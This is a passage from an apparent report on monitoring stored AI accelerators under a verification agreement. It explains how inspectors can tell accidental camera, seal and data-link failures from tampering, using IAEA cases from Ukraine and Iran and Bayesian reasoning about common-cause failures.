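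Taking accelerators out through the lid of a crate takes minutes, because someone has to open the loop, lift the lid, remove the contents and close everything again. An opening signal that lasts a fraction of a second is far too short for this. A knock or a loose connector could cause such a signal. In principle, an abandoned attempt could too, which is a reason to check the camera pictures even for brief signals.

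If a seal's fibre loop opens and stays open, it has probably broken, and either a careless forklift driver or a thief in a hurry could have broken it. If the loop opens for twelve minutes and then closes properly, somebody almost certainly handled it, since a snapped fibre doesn't mend itself, although a bad connector might lose contact and regain it. The handling may still be innocent. Fournier explains that the IAEA allows some hosts to attach and detach electronic seals themselves, and that inspectors then compare the recorded openings with the activities the host has declared. An opening that matches a declared repair is unremarkable. If the host declared nothing, somebody may only have forgotten the paperwork, but the inspectorate should insist on a recount of that crate.

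Vibration, temperature changes and ageing batteries can also disturb electronic equipment, and the best way to recognise these causes is to look for patterns across many seals. If 40 seals near an outside wall signal brief openings in the coldest hour of the night, cold is the likely cause. Signals that follow the forklift's route during working hours suggest vibration. These are inferences from how such equipment generally works. The IAEA's handbook gives no rates for false alarms of this kind, so a new inspectorate would have to measure those rates in its own halls before relying on the patterns.

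Batteries are easier to plan for. The IAEA says the main batteries in its seal last two years. With one such seal on each of 625 crates, technicians at the example site would change the batteries in about six seals a week on average. If they had installed all the seals in the same month, all 625 would need new batteries at once, and a late technician could cause hundreds of faults within a few weeks. An analyst who notices that a seal behaves abnormally should therefore first check when its batteries were last changed. The seal can also run on external power, which avoids the problem but makes the seal depend on the mains.

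A seal that can no longer sign its messages warrants a faster response than one that briefly signals an opening. If anyone opens the electronic housing, the seal erases its secret keys and becomes unusable. A small emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, can power this erasure even when the main batteries are flat. An electronic fault might also destroy the keys, so their loss doesn't prove tampering, but a flat main battery shouldn't be accepted as the explanation.

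The inspectorate can connect up to 32 of these seals in a chain and read them through one connection. In a full chain, a fault in that connection would cut off readings from 32 crates, which hold 2,560 accelerators. The seals would keep recording to their own memories, so the analyst should treat the lost readings as a broken link until the stored records show otherwise.

An electronic seal can also trigger an NGSS camera to take a picture as soon as the seal is opened, instead of at the next scheduled time. For material that is hard to reach, the IAEA often uses two independent devices, chosen so that no single fault or act of tampering can affect both. A camera failure is much less worrying when 31 seals below the camera report no openings than when the hall has no seals. But the seals can't rule out that somebody cut through the side of a crate or carried the whole crate away.

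### Missing data

When data stop arriving, it matters most whether the records still exist on site. A cut cable, a faulty router or an outage at the local telephone company interrupts transmission but leaves the records intact, and the backlog fills the gap once the link is restored. A deliberate cut looks exactly like a fault while the link is down, but if the equipment keeps recording, it only delays the evidence. A deliberate cut would therefore make most sense alongside something that stops the recording, such as a power cut or damage to the cameras, and the analyst should watch for that combination.

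If the link comes back and some records are missing or fail their digital signature check, the failure is more serious, but accidents can still be the cause. Memory cards wear out, storage fills up, and a clock that resets itself can put pictures in the wrong order. A failed signature check proves that the data changed or the key was wrong, but not that anyone intended it, since one damaged bit can make the check fail.

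The pattern of the damage gives some indication of its cause. A worn memory card tends to spoil pictures regardless of what they show. If the only missing pictures are those from 2 to 3 a.m. at one end of the hall, and the numbered pictures before and after are intact, wear is a poor explanation. A second copy can settle the matter faster. If the copy inside the camera passes its signature check and the copy in the site's storage unit doesn't, something went wrong after the picture left the camera, and the inspectorate still has an intact copy. If neither copy survives, the analyst can't do much more from a distance.

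### The lost links in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tested much of this in 2022. Russian forces entered the Chornobyl site on 24 February and took control of the Zaporizhzhia plant on 4 March. IAEA cameras, seals and radiation monitors at both sites normally sent their data to Vienna. The IAEA later reported that transmission from Chornobyl stopped on 27 February. It first mentioned the loss publicly nine days after it happened, in its *Update 15* (2022).

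The next day, the IAEA's *Update 16* (2022) reported that data from Zaporizhzhia had also stopped arriving. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said the reason was not immediately clear. The equipment could store its data on site, but he was uncertain how much storage space it had and whether it was still working.

The IAEA couldn't tell from the pattern of lost data alone whether the cause was tampering or war damage. Tampering must have seemed a serious possibility, because an occupying army controlled both sites and data from Ukraine's three other nuclear power plants kept arriving. But war damage would have produced the same pattern.

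The order of events at Chornobyl ruled out one innocent explanation for the start of the data loss, a power cut. The site lost its off-site power on 9 March, ten days after the data had stopped, and got it back on 14 March, according to the IAEA's *Update 22* (2022). The data link stayed down until late April, so the power cut doesn't explain why the loss lasted so long either. An analyst at a chip site could make the same check within minutes if the equipment's clocks agreed.

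The IAEA reported in mid-March that data from Zaporizhzhia were arriving again. Inspectors reached Chornobyl on 26 April and verified the nuclear material, which re-established continuity of knowledge without waiting for the missing data. Technicians installed a satellite connection and also repaired monitoring equipment, so the link had not been the only problem. In May, the IAEA's *Update 75* (2022) announced that transmission from Chornobyl had fully resumed, but by early July the IAEA was again missing part of the data.

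Zaporizhzhia had two more interruptions, from 30 May to 12 June and from 25 June to 1 July. After the longer one, the IAEA downloaded the images its cameras had stored during the outage so that inspectors could confirm they had not lost continuity of knowledge. According to Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022), Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that ran the plant, said that protected servers there had preserved all the data. It also said that it and the telephone company Vodafone had restored the link on 10 June, two days before the IAEA's date. Energoatom and the IAEA were working together and still gave different end dates, so an analyst shouldn't make too much of a small mismatch between a host's log and the inspectorate's.

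In a summary that September, the IAEA (2022) attributed the interruptions at both sites to service failures by local mobile and landline providers. Although the interruption at one site had lasted two months, the agency told its Board of Governors that it had recovered all the safeguards data from both large sites. The summary does not explain how inspectors checked the recovered records. The agency had found no sign that anyone had diverted nuclear material.

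Data links also fail in peacetime, and even in Ukraine some interruptions had little to do with the fighting. The South Ukraine plant, which was under Ukrainian control and far from the front line, briefly lost data transmission over a weekend in April, and the IAEA worked remotely with the operator to restore it.

A chip inspectorate could hope for the same outcome only under similar conditions. The staff at the Ukrainian plants wanted the data to reach Vienna, and the IAEA praised them as highly responsive in fixing problems. A host hiding the removal of chips would be slower to fix them. Blaming the telephone companies also doesn't explain why their service failed, so somebody could still have ordered an interruption. Spent fuel is harder to move than chips, so losing sight of it for two months is less alarming than losing sight of chips for as long.

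The recovered data didn't replace inspections either. The seals on Zaporizhzhia's dry storage casks can't transmit their readings, so inspectors had to check them in person, and they couldn't reach the plant until September. By then, yearly checks at two reactors were well overdue. The agency had counted on remote data when it planned how often to visit Ukrainian sites, which is sensible unless the link fails at a site inspectors can't reach. A chip inspectorate that replaces visits with a remote link should agree in advance on how soon inspectors may visit if the link fails.

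The equipment also needs enough storage to outlast a long interruption. An older IAEA camera could keep up to 150,000 pictures on a two-gigabyte card, enough for almost three years at one picture every ten minutes but less than two days at one every second. A chip site that took a picture every ten seconds would need room for about 510,000 pictures per camera to cover the 59 days from 27 February to 27 April. Modern memory can easily hold that many, and Grossi's uncertainty in March 2022 is a good reason to buy much more than seems necessary and to record the capacity at headquarters.

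Someone would then have to review the backlog. Twenty cameras would produce about 10 million pictures in 59 days. *Containment and Surveillance* reports that recording only when the scene changes can cut the number by a factor of up to 20. That would still leave 500,000, though a hall where nothing moves should produce fewer. Until the review is complete, the inspectorate has the data but can't claim continuity of knowledge.

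### Which record to check first

| Event | Record that best separates accident from tampering | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Camera stops | Battery, temperature and casing readings in the last messages, and which other devices failed | Why a healthy camera died without warning |
| Camera works but its view is dark or blocked | Neighbouring cameras' pictures from the same minute | Whether the person who blocked the view or switched off the lights meant to hide something |
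| Power cut | How far the cut extended beyond the site, and when each battery took over and ran out | Whether the host state caused or exploited a real blackout |
| Seal alarm | How long the loop stayed open and whether it closed again, together with camera pictures | Whether a forklift or a thief broke the loop, if no picture shows it |
| Broken data link | Numbered and signed records on site, once the link returns | Whether the equipment is still recording, for as long as the link is down |
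| Records missing or failing their signature | A second copy in another place, and which hours and cameras the damage affects | Whether memory failed or somebody deleted the data, if no good copy survives |

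## Finding the cause on site and in the laboratory

An analyst at headquarters can often narrow down the cause of a failure, but somebody usually has to go to the site and collect the device to find out what was wrong with it. In the earlier example, a camera goes dark at 2 a.m. and the host's technician replaces its power supply at 7:30. When an inspector arrives two days later, the camera is working again and the best remaining evidence is the old power supply. A laboratory can check whether it really burned out, but only if the technician kept it, so an honest host whose technician threw it away has lost its best evidence that the failure was accidental.

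### From the storage hall to the laboratory

The inspectorate should first ask the host to leave everything as it is until an inspector has photographed the scene. Nobody should move crates in the affected row, sweep the floor, touch the camera or its cables, or reset anything at the switchboard. Many circuit breakers have different positions for "tripped" and "switched off", so an electrician who resets one, even to be helpful, destroys the evidence of which happened. The IAEA has a laser scanner that takes three-dimensional images of rooms and compares them with earlier ones. At a chip site, comparing a new scan with one from the day of installation would show which crates had shifted, unless the host had already put them back.

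The host will sometimes have a good reason not to wait, such as a smouldering cable that has to be disconnected. The agreement should list the emergencies in which the host may act alone, and require the host to film the scene before touching anything and throughout the work.

The inspector then secures the failed device, its storage and every part the host has already replaced, in containers that both sides seal. Nobody should switch the device on to see whether it still works, because starting it may overwrite the log of its last minutes. If the host gets to the storage first, the main danger is losing the recording. The host can't forge pictures signed with a key it doesn't have, but it can easily pocket or destroy a memory card.

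The inspector should next list everyone who could have reached the device, its cables or its power supply since it was last known to work. The list should include cleaners, contractors and the inspectorate's own technicians, who can also damage equipment by accident. The inspector should interview these people separately and soon. If the host questions them first, they will know which version their employer prefers, and even honest witnesses may start to remember what their colleagues told them instead of what they saw. The inspector should also collect door logs quickly, because many entry systems overwrite old records after a few weeks.

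The inspector should ask for the host's logs of power, repairs and deliveries for several weeks before and after the event. An altered entry is easier to spot in a long log than in a six-hour extract, and a long log also shows how the host handles ordinary repairs. Before comparing logs, the inspector needs to note how far each clock is from the correct time, because a ten-minute error can make a technician who entered the hall after a failure appear to have entered before it. The inspectorate should request records directly from the grid operator, the telephone company and the weather service.

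The inspectorate should also get the host's explanation in writing before showing the host any of the inspectorate's data. A host that has already seen the battery readings can make up an explanation to fit them, so the inspectorate can't use the readings to test it.

Meanwhile, about 31 crates at the example site may have no camera covering them. The inspectorate should install a replacement as soon as it has photographed and removed the old camera, without waiting for the laboratory. The IAEA has a portable camera for temporary surveillance that can run for months on one set of batteries, and a chip inspectorate could keep a few of these under seal at each site. Using batteries also avoids connecting the new camera to a power line that may have destroyed the old one. If the host replaces the camera, it disturbs the screws and connectors that could show how the old one came loose, and the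 inspectorate has to rely on a camera that the host handled alone.

In the laboratory, technicians should begin with tests that change nothing, such as photographs and X-rays, and open the device last. They should work on a copy of the device's memory and compare the device with a healthy one from the same batch. If the host's own engineers have already taken it apart, technicians may be unable to tell the marks those engineers left from earlier ones.

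A technician who knows that a power supply came from a distrusted state may look harder for signs of sabotage. When the IAEA sends environmental samples to its network of laboratories, it doesn't tell them where the samples came from. A chip inspectorate could likewise hide the origin of a suspect power supply by sending it together with several that wore out in ordinary use.

A burnt component found in the laboratory suggests a cause, but the investigators still need to make a working device fail in the same way. That device must have the same parts and software version, and the investigators must know the temperature, voltage and wiring in the hall when the original failed. If the host rewired the hall afterwards, even just to prevent another failure, this is much harder.

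### The cameras that lost the date

The IAEA learned the importance of reproducing a fault when its first digital cameras began to fail. According to *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, the agency had started replacing its analogue cameras in the 1990s because spare parts and manufacturer support were becoming hard to get. It began testing the digital systems in 1996 and corrected a number of problems. Only one camera failed in 170 unit-months of field trials (the combined months of operation of all the test units). Its data had become corrupted, and the investigators suspected poor electrical grounding between the camera and its server.

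One failure in 170 months would have met the IAEA's later target of 150, but a single failure is very weak evidence of a failure rate. The result was compatible with a true average as short as about 30 months between failures. With 200 cameras in service, an average of 170 months would mean 14 failures a year, while an average of 30 months would mean 80.

The IAEA approved the cameras in July 1998 and soon began to install them. Over the next year, some of them occasionally failed. The dates and times on their images changed, and the cameras lost their internal settings.

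These symptoms could easily have been mistaken for tampering. Someone who had removed nuclear material would have had good reason to change the timestamps on the pictures, and a camera that had lost its settings could look as if an intruder had reset it. An inspectorate that already distrusted the host might not have investigated much further.

The designer reasonably suspected an oscillator circuit, which produces a regular electrical pulse, because a faulty pulse could disrupt a clock. In December 1999 the cameras got new firmware, the software built into a device, to deal with this. The investigators expected the failures to stop once every camera had it, but between March and June 2000, cameras with the new firmware failed with the same symptoms.

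If failures were already rare, a few months without one after a repair are weak evidence that it worked. If a fault causes one failure every two months on average, there is a 22 percent chance of seeing none for three months even if the fault is still there. Waiting six months reduces that chance to 5 percent. As a rough rule, the inspectorate should wait three times the old average interval between failures before declaring a fault fixed.

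The IAEA's team spent June and July 2000 collecting data and subjecting cameras to magnetic pulses, electrical disturbances and communication tests. None of these tests reproduced the symptoms. In August the agency called in the designer and the manufacturer, and the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany bombarded one of the cameras with neutrons, which reproduced the full range of symptoms.

Later tests at the IAEA's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, supported the result. A neutron that strikes a chip can release charged particles, which leave a trail of electric charge that may flip a stored bit. Engineers call this a single event upset. It often does no permanent damage, so a technician who opened the camera afterwards might find nothing wrong. But if the flipped bit was part of the clock or the settings, the camera could lose the date or its configuration.

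The IAEA's specifications and environmental tests didn't mention radiation, so the developer had designed the cameras for places without it. In 2000 the agency installed some of them where neutron doses were high. Figures it later collected for conditions inside a reactor's containment building included a neutron dose of 30 millisieverts an hour, at which a worker would reach the usual yearly limit in 40 minutes. A longer field trial would not have exposed the problem if all the test cameras were in places with few neutrons.

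The first plausible explanation was wrong, or at best incomplete. The oscillator may have been a real weakness, but fixing it didn't stop the failures. The neutron explanation was much stronger because it passed two separate checks. Neutrons produced every symptom in a healthy camera, and the agency had put cameras where there were many neutrons. Pepper and colleagues call the evidence strong, which seems the right level of confidence, since nobody could confirm that a neutron had hit a particular chip on the day it failed. The grounding explanation from the trials also looks doubtful in hindsight, because that camera's symptoms were so similar.

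Arguing by elimination was most dangerous in July 2000, when the investigators had tested the obvious innocent causes and reproduced none of the symptoms. Anyone who concluded that only tampering remained would have wrongly accused a host, because neutrons had caused the failures. Failure to reproduce a fault may only mean that nobody has tried the right conditions yet.

An inspectorate can lower this risk by checking early whether cameras at other hosts' sites have the same symptoms. If unconnected hosts all have cameras that lose the date, a shared design fault is much more likely than a shared method of cheating.

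The physical cause also has to be plausible at the site. Cosmic rays produce a few neutrons everywhere, so cameras in a chip storage hall might very occasionally suffer the same upset. But nothing in a warehouse should emit neutrons in the quantities found near a reactor, so repeated neutron upsets at a chip site would be a serious warning, even though they would be an ordinary nuisance at a power plant.

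Afterwards the American testing company Wyle Laboratories ran eight of the agency's camera systems through much harsher trials. The systems withstood heat, cold, humidity, shocks and power dips of up to a second, and continued to work after simulated lightning surges of 2,000 volts. Radiation remained a problem, and a system that had worked through very short voltage spikes of 750 volts stopped at 900. The voltage result matters to a chip inspectorate because either faulty machinery on the same circuit or a saboteur could produce such spikes, and the laboratory would see the same failure in both cases.

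The US programme that supports IAEA safeguards paid over $500,000 to identify and correct the camera problems, on top of what it paid for independent testing. Wyle's tests cost less than 10 percent of the total. Two of the five people who wrote the account worked for Wyle, which gave them a reason to favour independent testing, but the figures support their view. They also found that Wyle had learned about the conditions inside the plants by telephone and had no written document to check them against. A chip inspectorate will have the same difficulty reproducing a fault if it doesn't record the conditions in each hall when it installs its cameras.

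### A destroyed camera at Karaj

The IAEA could examine its failing digital cameras as often as it liked, but it had almost no control over the evidence when it lost four cameras in 2021 at a workshop near Karaj, northwest of Tehran. The workshop made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges that enrich uranium.

In February that year, Iran stopped carrying out parts of the 2015 nuclear deal but agreed to let the agency's cameras keep recording. The recordings stayed in Iran, which would hand them over if the parties restored the deal. By summer the agency had only informal indications from Iranian officials that its equipment was still running, so it had none of the remote evidence an analyst would normally examine first.

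*Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) describes an apparent sabotage attack on the site on 23 June, for which Iran blamed Israel. Iran then removed all four cameras. According to the IAEA's report of 7 September, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the agency asked on 9 July to check the cameras, got no reply and asked again on 12 August. Iran showed them to inspectors at its atomic energy organisation on 4 September, 73 days after the attack.

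The inspectors found one camera destroyed, one severely damaged and two apparently intact. They recovered the storage media from all but the destroyed camera and put them under seal without examining them, so they couldn't tell whether the data were readable. The remnants of the destroyed camera included neither its storage medium nor its recording unit. Two days later the agency asked Iran to find both and explain why they were missing.

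Iranian officials gave various accounts of what had happened to the cameras. Soon after the September report, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said the cameras were unnecessary because the other parties had not kept their commitments, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. In October, Iran told the agency that its "security and judicial authorities" were investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, according to AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021). The agency categorically rejected the idea that they had. In December, an unnamed Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the missing storage device, according to *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

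Business Recorder reported that month that Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, doubted that the footage was really missing. He had some reason to doubt it, because although an explosion can destroy a memory unit, inspectors recovered the storage medium of the severely damaged camera, and one would expect some fragments of the missing one. The missing unit is still only weak evidence that Iran concealed anything. Iranian investigators could have taken it as evidence in a sabotage case, or workers could have thrown it out with the debris. Somebody could also have removed it because it showed work that Iran wanted to hide.

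The camera's destruction and the missing recording therefore need separate explanations. Even if an outside attacker destroyed the camera, the host could have withheld the recording afterwards. A chip inspectorate that concluded a fire or attack was real would still have to investigate what happened to the memory card.

The agency also couldn't inspect the workshop. Under a joint statement of 12 September, Iran let inspectors service the cameras and replace their storage media everywhere else. But it turned them away at Karaj on 26 September, according to a second IAEA report under the same title, issued that day. The inspectors had wanted to install new cameras or, if repairs were continuing, to confirm that production had not restarted. Davenport reports two more refusals in October. Iran argued that it was not legally obliged to let the agency replace the cameras, but the agency considered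 the refusal contrary to the joint statement. Davenport also cites officials who told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had made parts for about 170 centrifuges at Karaj since August, although the newspaper reported no evidence that Iran was diverting them to secret work.

On 15 December the IAEA agreed, as a compromise, to give Iran a sample camera that Iranian security and judicial officials could analyse while inspectors watched. This is a good idea for chip sites, where a host may suspect that a monitoring camera is spying on it. The host's experts can take apart an identical camera without touching the one that matters as evidence. The agency installed new cameras at Karaj by the end of December. In January 2022 Iran said it was moving the work to Esfahan, and the agency sealed the machines at Karaj and removed its cameras, according to the IAEA's *Vérification et contrôle en République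 islamique d'Iran* (2022), the French version of its March report.

The IAEA later reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2022) that the incident had damaged equipment and led to a loss of data, but it did not accuse Iran of destroying the recording. The agency was not certain that the workshop had produced nothing before the new cameras arrived. It could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about the production of rotor tubes and bellows since February 2021, but it thought it could still check whether any future Iranian declaration was consistent with the remaining evidence.

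Centrifuge parts, like chips, can be counted but can't be detected by their radiation. But Karaj was a factory, so the agency didn't know how many parts there should be after the gap in monitoring. A chip storage site holds a fixed stock, which inspectors can check again even if nobody finds the missing recording.

The agreement must also give the inspectorate the right to read what it recovers. At Karaj, the inspectors recovered three storage media but sealed them without reading them, so the agency could not know whether one of the surviving cameras had recorded what happened to the fourth.

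### What a removed seal can prove

Seals are much easier to take back to a laboratory than cameras, and the IAEA has examined them routinely for decades. In 2009 it detached and verified 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place, according to its equipment handbook. If each of the 18,750 crates at the 30 invented chip sites had a metal seal that inspectors replaced once a year, the laboratory would have almost as many seals to examine as the IAEA detached in 2009.

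Inspectors have used the traditional metal seal since the 1960s. A wire runs around whatever they want to keep closed, and its ends meet inside a small capsule with a brass and copper body. A copper cap snaps onto the base, and the seal can be used only once. Heidi Smartt of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons and engineering laboratory, told Nuclear Engineering International that staff give each seal its own fingerprint before use by putting solder and scratches on the inside and photographing the pattern.

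When IAEA inspectors return, they check the wire and the sealed enclosure at the site before they cut the wire and take the seal to headquarters. This order matters because an intact seal doesn't rule out a damaged crate. At headquarters, staff open the capsule and compare the markings inside with the earlier picture. A counterfeit should have different scratches inside, even if the number on the outside is correct, and a seal that somebody forced open and closed again should have altered scratches.

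If the wire is already broken, the ends may show how it broke. A wire torn by a forklift usually has stretched, uneven strands, whereas a cutting tool leaves them pinched or cleanly sheared. The inspector should photograph the old break and make the new cut well away from it, so that the laboratory can tell the two apart.

Neither kind of break shows whether someone broke the seal deliberately. A worker may cut the wrong seal by mistake, and a thief may use a forklift because a torn wire looks accidental. A simple metal seal does not record when it was broken, so the laboratory can determine only that it broke between two visits. The inspectorate needs other records to find out whether it broke during a camera outage.

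Signs of concealment, such as a wire glued back together or a counterfeit seal with a copied number, are much better evidence of intent, because accidents don't produce them. If the laboratory finds either, and can rule out a mix-up in its own records, somebody tried to deceive the inspectorate. The laboratory still can't tell whom that person was working for. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, an ethnographic and archival study of the IAEA's seals, traces how they were used to produce knowledge about "state intentions" up to Iran's referral to the UN Security Council in 2006. A seal can support a judgement about a state's intentions, but people need other evidence as well to make one.

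Taking a seal to headquarters also lets the host blame the inspectorate for any damage. If the laboratory reports altered markings three weeks later, the host can say the damage occurred in an inspector's luggage. Both sides should therefore photograph the seal on the crate and sign the container in which it travels. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, give timeliness as a reason for a metal seal that inspectors can verify in the field. At a chip site, the host's representative could also watch the field check, which would make the result harder to dispute. The inspectorate should still send any seal that fails this check to a laboratory, since a handheld reader may show that something has changed but not how.

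## Weighing accident against tampering

The inspectorate must combine its logs, alarms and laboratory results into a judgement, and intuition is a poor guide for this. If a camera fails on the same day that a seal on a crate in its view signals an opening, two unrelated faults could easily be the more likely explanation, given the failure rates at the example site, even though most people would suspect the host.

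Hospital investigators face a similar problem when a nurse comes under suspicion because many patients died on her shifts. Unlike the police in most murder cases, they don't know whether there was a murder at all, since very ill patients also die naturally. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), written for the Royal Statistical Society, explains how to reason about such cases. Much of its advice also applies to cameras that may simply have worn out.

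### From a failed camera to a probability

Their basic tool is Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if somebody tampered, divided by its probability if the failure was an accident. Evidence with a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of tampering by 10. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence is equally probable either way, and a ratio below 1 favours accident.

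The example calculation rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental camera failures at all 30 sites | 48 a year | The IAEA's 2014 target of 150 months between failures |
| Staged camera outages at all 30 sites | One in ten years | Invented |
| Chance that one of the 31 seals in the camera's view raises an alarm on the same day by accident | 0.7 percent | The same 150 months, if every seal failure looks like an opening |
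| Chance that tampering sets off such an alarm | 50 percent | Invented |
| Share of accidental failures that happen while the loading dock is open | 5 percent | Invented: the dock opens for about eight hours a week, and accidents are equally likely at any hour |
| Share of staged outages that happen while the dock is open | 100 percent | Invented: a crate has to leave through the dock |
| Link between the seal alarm and the dock hours, once the cause of the outage is known | None | Invented |

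The network has 480 accidental failures for every staged one, so the odds that a given failure is staged start at 1 to 480, or about 0.2 percent. The seal alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.0068, or about 74. This raises the odds to 74 to 480, or about 13 percent. If the analyst then learns that the dock was open when the camera failed, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. It raises the odds of tampering to about 3 to 1, or about 75 percent.

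Counting cases gives the same answer. Over 1,000 years, the network would have 48,000 accidental outages and 100 staged ones. About 326 of the accidental outages and 50 of the staged ones would coincide with a seal alarm, so 50 of these 376 cases would be tampering. About 16 of the 326 accidental outages and all 50 staged ones would also fall in dock hours, so 50 of the remaining 66 or so cases would be tampering.

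The absence of an alarm is evidence against tampering. If the seals raise no alarm, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.993, or about a half, so the odds of tampering fall from 1 in 480 to roughly 1 in 950. The change is modest because the example assumes that half of all tampering sets off no alarm.

The chance that an alarm means tampering depends on how common tampering is compared with accidents, as well as on how likely each is to produce the alarm. Concluding that tampering is 99.3 percent likely because an accident has only a 0.7 percent chance of producing the alarm is an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Green and colleagues illustrate it with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects nine out of ten cases but also gives a positive result for one healthy person in 100. A person who tests positive has only about a 1 in 12 chance of being ill, because healthy people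 far outnumber sick ones and so produce most of the positive results. Accidental camera failures likewise outnumber staged ones.

The same arithmetic limits what a single suspicious finding can show. In a discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one commenter questioned the idea that random checks need to catch only one instance of cheating, and expected the proposal's automated inspectors to flag many innocent cases. A single flag is enough to show cheating only if flagged cases are almost never innocent, but 480 out of 481 camera failures at the example site are innocent.

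### Changing the assumptions

The invented rate of staged outages has a huge effect on the answer:

| Staged outages in the whole network | Probability of tampering after the camera failure alone | With a same-day seal alarm | With the alarm and an open dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 2 percent | 61 percent | 97 percent |
| One in 10 years | 0.2 percent | 13 percent | 75 percent |
| One in 100 years | 0.02 percent | 1.5 percent | 23 percent |
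| One in 1,000 years | 0.002 percent | 0.15 percent | 3 percent |

Together, the alarm and the open dock have a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,500 in favor of tampering. Tampering is then the better explanation only if hosts stage an outage more often than about once in 31 years. Nobody has the data to say whether they would, so two analysts who agree on every fact about the outage could reach opposite conclusions.

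Assuming that a cheat always stages the outage while the dock is open can do the most damage. If the dock was closed, the ratio is zero, so no later evidence can raise the probability of tampering, not even a film of somebody carrying chips out through a window. It would be wiser to assume that 90 percent of staged outages happen while the dock is open. This lowers the final probability only from 75 to 73 percent if the dock was open, and leaves it at 1.6 percent if the dock was closed, which further evidence can still raise.

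Accidents are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the week. Green and colleagues describe a hospital where most recorded deaths happened in the morning, when most nurses were on duty. Full-time nurses there were present for more deaths than they were absent for, though they had done nothing wrong. In a storage hall, forklifts knock cables loose and electricians trip breakers mainly during working hours. If 20 percent of accidental failures happened while the dock was open, the ratio for the open dock would fall from 20 to 5, and the final probability from 75 to 43 percent. The inspectorate should measure this share from its own failure records before it treats the hour of a failure as evidence.

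It also has to decide in advance what counts as a matching alarm. If the analyst would have been just as impressed by an alarm up to three days before or after the camera failure, the chance of an accidental match rises to almost 5 percent, and the probability of tampering given the alarm is about 2 percent instead of 13 percent. The analyst may not notice having widened the window, because the alarm did come on the same day. A rule written before the event removes any doubt about which window applies.

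### When one fault explains both signs

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent under each explanation, meaning that one sign doesn't make another more likely. A shared power supply can easily violate this condition.

Suppose the seals and the camera share a mains circuit, and one accidental camera failure in ten comes from a voltage surge that also sets off a seal alarm. The chance of a same-day alarm after an accident then rises from 0.7 percent to almost 11 percent. The ratio for the alarm falls from 74 to less than 5, and the probability of tampering falls from 13 percent to 1 percent.

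Counting the open dock as evidence would still raise the probability of tampering to 16 percent. But if the dock door's motor causes the surges, they all happen while the door is in use, so the open dock adds almost no evidence and the probability stays at about 1 percent. Someone who didn't know about the wiring would have calculated 75 percent from the same events.

The analyst can often check for a surge in the state-of-health data. If the voltage was steady when the camera failed, a surge is no longer a good explanation, and the ratio for the alarm goes most of the way back to 74. If there was a surge, the alarm adds almost no evidence, although somebody could have caused the surge on purpose. Without voltage readings, the analyst should use the lower figure, because the one-in-ten assumption is reasonable for devices on one circuit.

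Signs can also depend on each other because of how the inspectorate uses them. Baker and colleagues suggest that cameras could help confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips or with other verification equipment. When a camera used this way fails, the inspectorate has less reason to trust the equipment the camera was monitoring, so a clean reading from that equipment becomes weaker evidence of innocence.

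### Two cameras on the same day

If each camera system fails on average once in 150 months, the chance that two particular ones fail independently on a given day is about 1 in 21 million. Coincidence is therefore a very poor explanation when two neighbouring cameras stop together. But many shared causes are innocent, so the joint failure doesn't show that the host tampered with them.

Nuclear power plants have the best data on how often paired equipment fails together, because their safety depends on backups not failing along with the main equipment. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) cites a general average of 0.0205 for pairs of components, meaning that about 2 percent of the failures in a pair disable both. This average is only a rough guide for cameras, since it comes from equipment such as pumps and valves. At this rate, a given pair of cameras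 would fail together from a shared cause about once in 310 years. They would fail together by coincidence about once in 57,000 years.

Leaving out shared causes of failure can make a weak case for tampering look strong. Suppose the 600 camera systems are wired in 300 pairs, each pair on its own circuit, and the one staged outage in ten years disables a pair. If the analyst compares tampering only with coincidence, the odds are about 19 to 1 for tampering, or 95 percent. But at the nuclear rate, the 300 pairs would also have about one innocent joint failure a year. Including these lowers the probability of tampering to about 9 percent. That is still far above the 0.2 percent for a single failed camera, so a joint failure deserves a faster response than a single one.

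The 2 percent average also combines causes with very different rates. For failures from extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a cooling water intake, Wishart and colleagues report 21.9 percent, about ten times the average. They argue that such failures are not random and that engineers should treat them as consequences of the event that caused the stress. An inspectorate could do the same after a storm. If six cameras fail in one flood, the analyst should treat the failures as one piece of evidence about the flood, and ask how likely the flood was and whether it would have disabled those six.

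Similar components are the most likely to fail together. When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, models common-cause failures, it groups components that share features such as a manufacturer, a maintenance regime or an environment. By that standard, all the cameras at a chip site probably belong in one group. In its guidance on collecting failure data, the NRC also counts components that are degraded but have not failed as part of a common-cause event. Investigators could therefore inspect the cameras that still work. If a surge destroyed one camera, others on the same circuit may also have damaged parts, whereas someone who disabled a single camera by hand would have left the others untouched.

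Identifying the shared cause of several failures may still not show whether they were accidental or deliberate. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example of a pump that failed because of high humidity. A steam leak had made the room humid, but the pump was vulnerable only because maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly. At a chip site, a leaking roof might short-circuit two cameras because a technician had left a junction box open. The water would be the common cause and the leak would be an accident, but the technician could have left the box open through carelessness or to prepare for tampering.

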